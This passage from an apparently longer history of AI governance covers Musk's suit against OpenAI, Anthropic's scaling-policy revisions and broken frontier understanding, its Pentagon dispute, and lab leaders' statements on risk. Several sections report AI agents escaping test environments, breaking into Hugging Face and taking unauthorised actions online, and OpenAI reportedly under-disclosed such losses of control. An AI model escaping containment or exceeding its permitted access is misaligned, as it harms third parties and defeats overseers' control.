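Musk had relied on trust more than any other large funder in this history. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had published its reasons for its grant and the terms of its partnership. Musk testified that he gave OpenAI about $38 million in quarterly donations and rent, far less than the $1 billion he had first pledged. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk gave the money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust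 to enforce".

By 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, but they disagreed about who would run it. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that Musk insisted on complete control at the start and said he would give it up later, but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman also said that Musk had pushed for a merger with Tesla, his car company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

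This is Altman's account, and he was a defendant, but it is consistent with the emails from the time, and it undermines Musk's case. Musk's co-founders would not accept his spoken assurance about control and asked for it in writing. Musk then kept donating in reliance on their assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, apparently without making written assurances a condition of his gifts. With his lawyers, he could have made each payment depend on a signed restriction and required OpenAI to return the money if it changed its structure.

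The best evidence for Musk's side was in Greg Brockman's private journal. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* paraphrases a November 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Two months earlier, after Musk threatened to stop his funding, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had told him they would continue with the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal entry in January 2026 when she let the case go to trial.

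The entry shows that Brockman saw a conflict between what OpenAI was telling people and what it might do. That is damaging, particularly since he testified that his stake is now worth about $30 billion. But the entry does not establish that anyone promised Musk the structure would never change. Brockman could have been thinking through a choice he had not yet made, and the nonprofit still controlled the company OpenAI created in 2019.

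OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Its lawyers said he had wanted a for-profit himself, left OpenAI when he could not control it, and sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. On his first day on the stand, Musk had told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity," according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

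Musk's motives were probably as mixed as OpenAI claimed, but that does not refute his argument. A donor may ask for control, fail to get it, and then give money because the others promise to keep the organisation charitable. If they made Musk that promise, his earlier ambitions would not cancel it. But understandings between friends are usually vague, and each side later remembers the version that suits it. Musk could remember a commitment to a nonprofit, while the others could remember agreeing only on a goal.

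### Zilis's position

Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and the mother of four of his children, knew both sides well. She kept him informed during the 2017 negotiations and served on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, after he had left it in 2018.

Such a go-between can be useful to both sides. OpenAI kept friendly contact with a former donor who, according to Altman, people feared might take revenge, and Musk kept a close associate on the board. But a director owes loyalty to the organisation, and Musk, OpenAI's estranged co-founder, launched a competitor in the year Zilis left the board. Holden Karnofsky had a milder form of the same problem when he was a director and his partner worked at OpenAI.

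Her position did not help Musk in court. The Next Web reports that she did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments. This counts against him, because she was probably the witness with the most personal reason to support it. Her three years on the board were also hard to reconcile with his claim that he did not grasp the extent of OpenAI's change until 2022. That is true even if she told him nothing confidential, because the main events were public.

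### The verdict of May 2026

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024. He accused the OpenAI defendants of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that it had announced both its for-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

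The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had made Musk a binding promise, whether they broke it, or whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. It also left open whether a donor like Musk can enforce a charity's purpose, which is normally the state's job. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the court to drop him from the case when Musk named him as a party.

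Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff answered the verdict with one word, "appeal". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. It is unclear whether the appeal has progressed since then.

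The time limit is a particular problem for people who rely on goodwill. Suing a friend at the first sign of a broken understanding ends the friendship, so it is natural to wait and complain privately. By the time a funder is certain, the legal claim may have expired. Reluctance to end a friendship can only partly explain Musk's delay, because his relationship with Altman had soured well before 2024.

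### What the nonprofit gave up

David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk's side, criticised both Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the recapitalization, according to The Mendocino Voice. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value to others in both transactions without adequately assessing what it received in return, and he questioned whether the terms were fair to it.

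OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job.

Both men had a point. A stake of $200 billion makes the Foundation extraordinarily rich, but it doesn't show that the Foundation got a fair price, which depends on what its old rights were worth. The stake's increase from $130 billion came from OpenAI's rising valuation, not from better terms.

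A simplified example shows how much depends on the caps. Suppose they had let investors and staff share in the first $1 trillion of value, with the nonprofit holding 2% of that and everything above it. Leaving the warrant aside:

| OpenAI's total value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | about $320 billion | about $340 billion |
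| $5 trillion | about $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does far better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but far worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI might make it, which is the outcome the profit caps were meant for. OpenAI has not published the actual caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot properly calculate the difference.

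Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour as a witness. He had no expertise in valuing OpenAI's technology, and he based his opinions on facts they asked him to assume. OpenAI says independent financial advisers guided the nonprofit's board, and Jennings had a separate bank examine the deal for her before she decided not to object. Her review is the best evidence that the price was defensible. But she and Bonta were also negotiating over safety and control, and they could have accepted a lower price to get concessions on those.

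Money was also easier to replace than control. The Foundation can fund a great deal of safety research with $200 billion, but it cannot buy back the right to decide what happens to AGI. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, which could bias the committee that decides whether to hold back a model.

### California's suit over OpenAI's safeguards

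On 16 November 2026, about a year after agreeing not to oppose the recapitalization, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack that July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its precautions. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

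No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had already admitted in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the incident had not affected its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

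Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

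If this is accurate, the quarterly meetings in the memorandum did not give Bonta the information he needed. Even a state official with this kind of access can learn only what a company chooses to tell him, unless he can compel it to produce documents. But Bonta, unlike a friend, a funder or a part-time director, could respond with a subpoena and then a lawsuit.

The case is also an early test of the Safety and Security Committee. The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them, so the committee's power to stop a release would not have helped. But the committee also oversees safety during development. The Foundation is a defendant alongside the business it was supposed to supervise. It is not publicly known what the committee had learned about the earlier escapes, or whether it asked for changes.

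Bonta brought the suit under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary companies. He is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. Bonta is also asking for an order that controls how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more than either amount.

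## Anthropic under its safety-minded founders, 2022–2026

Anthropic's leaders, Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him, already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, as did many of their first investors. If a lab's decisions depend mainly on what its leaders believe, Anthropic should have acted differently from OpenAI and Google, where safety staff had to persuade the leaders. Sometimes it did, but it also began releasing some of the most capable AI models in the world, which several early supporters thought Amodei had ruled out.

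### The reported promise about the frontier

*The frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, talked with Amodei and understood that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who invested in 2022, reportedly had the same impression. Gwern understood from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research. It would release only second-best models, and would wait for a competitor to go further before catching up.

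No document containing such a promise has become public. The nearest thing is *Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The essay also explains that Anthropic generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". But it warns that too much caution could leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. A reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind, but the essay contains no rule about what the company would release. Amodei similarly said on podcasts that he thought Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than those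 of other organisations.

For about a year after Anthropic began releasing Claude, its models were consistent with what Moskovitz and Gwern had heard. Gwern considered Claude 2 substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The first real dispute came in March 2024, when Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks". Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 had scored higher, so the launch arguably moved the frontier very little. The announcement departed further from what Moskovitz and Gwern had heard than the models did, because Anthropic proposed in it that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

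If Amodei made the promise that Moskovitz remembers, the 2026 models show much more clearly than earlier ones that Anthropic no longer keeps it. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, the company called Fable 5 state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found that it beat basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin". Fable 5.2 followed in November. On Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, it beats the listed OpenAI and Google models on nine of the ten tests that compare it with either of them. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, it scored 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

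Anthropic employees have reportedly said that holding back was a de facto priority in the early years but never an explicit commitment. One employee, who had tried to work out the strategy before joining, remembered only that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release. Anthropic gave investors a different message in a pitch deck, since leaked, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern thought the deck could be consistent with the promise, since a company can train the best model without selling it. That is possible, but it would be odd to ask investors to fund a model that the company didn't plan to sell.

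Amodei most likely did plan to hold back in 2022, then changed his mind once ChatGPT had started a race that Anthropic could not slow by staying behind. Anthropic's decision to keep the first Claude private supports this, since it let OpenAI launch first. Changing the plan may well have been reasonable, but Anthropic should have told people about it, since some had invested in the company, joined it or defended it because of the old plan.

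To prevent this, the early investors could have asked for a written limit while Anthropic needed their money. As far as outsiders know, they relied on a conversation, much as Elon Musk had with OpenAI. They also kept that conversation private for more than a year, though they were the people best placed to notice that Anthropic was drifting from its assurance. Gwern disclosed the 2022 discussion only after Claude 3 had come out and Moskovitz had spoken about his own conversation.

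### The scaling policy and the commitment to pause

By the time of that dispute, Anthropic had put a different limit in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published on 19 September 2023, let the company build stronger models as long as its safety measures kept up. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

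The most important commitment covered what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis of the policy, also describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It built them to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. Within months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. But by the time Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had dropped an inconvenient promise in the 2023 version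 to define each level of safeguards before training models that needed the level below it. The change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main summary of revisions.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained the revision in unusual detail. The company had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would convince governments and competitors to act, but it was hard to tell when a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. Some safeguards that the higher levels seemed to need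 were beyond any single company, and the research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was blunter in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited heightened competition in a statement to Business Insider.

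The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on those goals but does not treat them as binding. The new version also keeps a narrower commitment to delay. Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

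If Anthropic were training a model that could seriously help a terrorist group, and the safeguards were a year away, the 2023 policy would have required it to stop until they were ready, whatever its competitors did. Under the new policy, it would wait while it believed it was well ahead, but could carry on if it thought OpenAI was close behind. Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The position is coherent, because a delay by the leader slows the whole field but may achieve little when several labs are level. However, every other lab can reason the same way, and the commitment no longer applies when a competitor is close behind, which is when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

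The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some people who had promoted responsible scaling policies saw it differently. One wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" and that the policies were meant to improve safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. Both views may be sincere, but researchers deciding whether to work at Anthropic in 2024 would have read the published commitment to pause, not its promoters' private priorities.

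Nobody outside the company can enforce the policy. Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and can revise it, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document. Version 3.0 adds outside reviewers, who see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their criticism, but Anthropic selects them and said in February that its models did not yet require their review.

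### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly because they knew they might change their minds or give in to investors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says they advise its board and management on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. They also hold a special class of shares that lets them choose three directors, a stronger formal right than Holden Karnofsky's single vote on OpenAI's board.

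The trustees' choices suggest they have not treated interest in catastrophic risk as the main qualification. They put Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on the board, and a critic who looked for evidence of his interest in the subject found none. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Experience of running a large company or dealing with governments is useful to a board, and DeepMind's founders had shown that choosing overseers for their interest in AI is also risky. But a director deciding whether a model is too risky to release will depend heavily on what Amodei's staff tell them.

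It is also unclear how much the Trust could do in a serious conflict. Critics had not been able to read Anthropic's agreement with its investors, and they could not tell whether directors chosen by the Trust could dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders may be able to undo the special shares. Even if the directors had a clear right to dismiss Amodei, Anthropic's staff and its suppliers of computing power could refuse to work with a successor, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. There is no known public example of the trustees using their power against Amodei.

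OpenAI is now under more outside supervision than Anthropic in one respect. It began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions when it restructured. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and no state official represents the people its mission is supposed to help. Its founders avoided OpenAI's conflict between a charity and its investors, but they also gave regulators fewer legal grounds to intervene.

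### Claude Mythos Preview and the Pentagon

The clearest evidence that the founders' values mattered comes from two decisions in 2026. In April Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software, instead of putting the model on general sale. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that the model was better at finding them.

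The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 to selected groups and Fable 5 to everyone. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes them as identical apart from their limits on users. Fable 5 also limited what it would do for people working on AI, and one critic quoted by Fortune argued that concentrating such abilities in one company slows scientific progress. The objection is fair, since a lab that withholds its best model for safety also keeps an advantage over everyone else, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive counted for more. For Mythos Preview, safety is the more convincing explanation because the danger was specific and the lost sales were large.

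The dispute with the Pentagon hurt Anthropic more and is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US military in July 2025. It wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

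Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one supply chain risk designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national-security risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. The control that a careful developer uses to limit what its model does therefore became a legal argument against buying from that developer.

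On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the government had not given it the notice and chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

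The contract was worth little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. The larger risks were losing business from defence contractors and fighting the government while preparing to sell shares. Amodei accepted those risks to keep two limits that Google, OpenAI and others did not insist on in the same form. A different chief executive would probably have signed. The founders' values changed what Anthropic did but had little visible effect on the outcome, because competitors supplied the military with AI for the purposes Anthropic had refused.

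### The comparison with OpenAI in August 2026

That summer both companies had trouble controlling their models in tests. In one of Anthropic's cases, a contractor misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In another, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and reported that the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic paused some of its work and then resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

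OpenAI went further in public. After finding that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, it introduced new safety practices, and Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

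The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the two companies had different models and OpenAI's agents had caused a much more serious incident. Anthropic had also already restricted Mythos Preview, so it may have needed a pause less. Still, anyone judging by the leaders' reputations would have expected Anthropic to slow down first. Altman had been under pressure from a public failure, which can make a less trusted leader act more cautiously than a trusted one.

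### The share sale and its obligations

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic, which investors then valued at $965 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). The public version of the filing, released on 2 November, showed the pressure on the company much more clearly. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from 144% to 47%, and Anthropic had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

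Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and this is the most important figure for safety. At the third quarter's rate, paying that sum would take all of the company's revenue for about thirteen years. It can meet these obligations only by growing very quickly, which it can do only by selling better models. Amodei's founding plan was for a safety lab of about fifty people, which could have stopped training for a year if it had been worried enough. If Anthropic did that now, it would owe suppliers enormous sums for computers it was not using. This affects what its leaders can decide, even if they all still care about preventing catastrophe.

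After the share sale, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to the TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Other coverage, including Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both accounts may be right, since delaying the training run also delays the launch.

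The delay was a real change to Anthropic's schedule, and no law required it. But it came three weeks after the company had released Fable 5.2, and the share price rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would hurt the business. A longer delay, or one that let a competitor overtake Anthropic, would show how much the founders are now willing to give up.

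### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, then put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

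The number is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it. It is striking mainly because a senior employee could keep his job after saying publicly that his industry might well kill everyone. On openness, at least, Anthropic's culture was different from OpenAI's before 2024.

His two judgements are also compatible, which points to a weakness in the scaling policy. Anthropic assesses risk from particular models. In the August *Risk Report*, it argues that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is low, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Each assessment could be correct, and every release justified, while the releases together brought the industry closer to systems that nobody can control. A researcher with Hubinger's views can therefore honestly approve this year's model and still be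 frightened of where the work leads. The policy gives that researcher an official way to object to a model, but not to the pace of development.

### Karnofsky's move and criticism from friends

Karnofsky has taken most of the routes by which safety advocates sought influence. He funded OpenAI, sat on its board, and then went to work for Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. He has since defended the company's approach, including in an interview with 80,000 Hours. There is nothing improper about this, and he understands the company's reasoning better than an outsider could. But he once ran the largest funder of AI safety work, and his move gave Anthropic an advocate whom much of the field already trusted for other reasons. It also left the field with one fewer person who had the money and standing to judge the company from outside.

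Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, is also an early investor in Anthropic. A small research group that accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise may therefore be criticising its donor's investment, its former grantmaker's employer, and a company where its own staff hope to work. The group could soften its wording even if nobody threatens it. Criticism that people decided not to publish is difficult to measure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

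For a time, Anthropic relied on contracts as well as friendship to limit criticism. Some of its severance agreements banned departing employees from criticising the company and from revealing the ban. OpenAI's similar terms became a scandal in May 2024, but Anthropic did not deal with its own until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised them in public. The good intentions of Anthropic's leaders had not prevented the practice, and publicity ended it, as it had at OpenAI.

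The ties have not kept criticism down in the long run. By late November 2026, Anthropic faced growing criticism from the safety community, which, according to Nolan, it had once counted as its closest ally. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its scaling policy because of its models' progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary, adds that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute.

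### Amodei's defence of competing at the frontier

Amodei answered critics in November, in the same essay where he proposed laws to slow AI development. He believes that the danger depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful company can improve the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

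He accepts that this strategy has "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence on its competitors but taking the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall. He also thinks it has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Anthropic has separately argued that if it paused alone, it would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

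The spread of safety frameworks in 2023 is good evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly copied Anthropic's idea, and governments then made parts of it compulsory. Companies also gave up fairly little by adopting the frameworks. When Anthropic put serious business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, its main competitors signed. The Race to the Top seems to work for practices that help a company recruit and require little sacrifice, and much less well for those that would require it to give up money or speed.

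Anthropic's example can also discourage other labs from making safety commitments. Discussing the new scaling policy, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should commit to pausing if Anthropic could not. Regulation would solve this problem, but Anthropic's support for it has had limits. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove the provisions of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before a catastrophe.

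Amodei writes that if Anthropic concluded that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He probably means it, but the essay's opening argument includes no test for reaching that conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though AI might be very hard to control until it had enough evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control it. The two statements put the burden of proof on opposite sides. An employee who thinks the time to stop has come would have to convince Amodei, as safety staff at other labs have to convince their own chief executives, and he would start with a much better understanding of the argument than those executives.

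## What lab leaders have said in public about the risks, 2015–2026

By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis at Google, had all said in public that AI could be catastrophic and that the labs should develop it more slowly. Executives rarely talk like this about their own products, and the safety advocates who had spent a decade getting to know them might count these statements as a success. That depends on whether the leaders got their views from the advocates, and on what they did when they had to respond to a bill or decide on a training run.

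### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. DeepMind's three founders attended, as did Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, who then worked at Google. FLI then published an open letter recommending research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and the DeepMind founders.

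Researchers could sign the letter without giving anything up. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so even some who thought superintelligence was a silly worry signed it. The conference also had a more tangible result, and few other meetings in this history led so quickly to something useful. Within days, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for safety research. That summer FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using money from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

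FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, ended with 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Hassabis, Musk and Google's Jeff Dean endorsed them, as did Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board the following year. The principles were more specific than the letter. Under them, for example, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards" and should keep AI that improves itself under "strict safety and control measures". But the principles set no thresholds, and nobody had the job of checking whether the signatories followed them. When ChatGPT came out, Google responded by accepting more risk, which is roughly what the principle on corner-cutting was meant to prevent.

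### The sentence of May 2023

In March 2023 FLI published another open letter, which asked all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign.

Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit to which Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million the year before. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, headed the list of signatories. Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo also signed, but sharing Altman's stated concern did not stop them from voting to dismiss him six months later.

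The sentence was a real change from 2015, because it named extinction and the chief executives of the three leading labs signed it. It made the subject respectable to politicians and journalists who had ignored it. But it required no sacrifice from the three men, who had earlier declined to sign a request for a specific one.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause he rejected in 2023 "made little sense" then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a decent argument about technical research but a weaker one about institutions, since governments could have used six months in 2023 to start building the testing bodies and legal powers he now wants.

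### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to help create a way to slow AI down. By the next day, 1,171 had signed. The letter cites the labs' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results. It calls for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and several people who had left OpenAI, including Jan Leike and John Schulman.

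Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the staff's letter, and pointed out that the staff were not yet asking anyone to slow down. This made the letter easy for the companies to support. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that the staff had turned to the government because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

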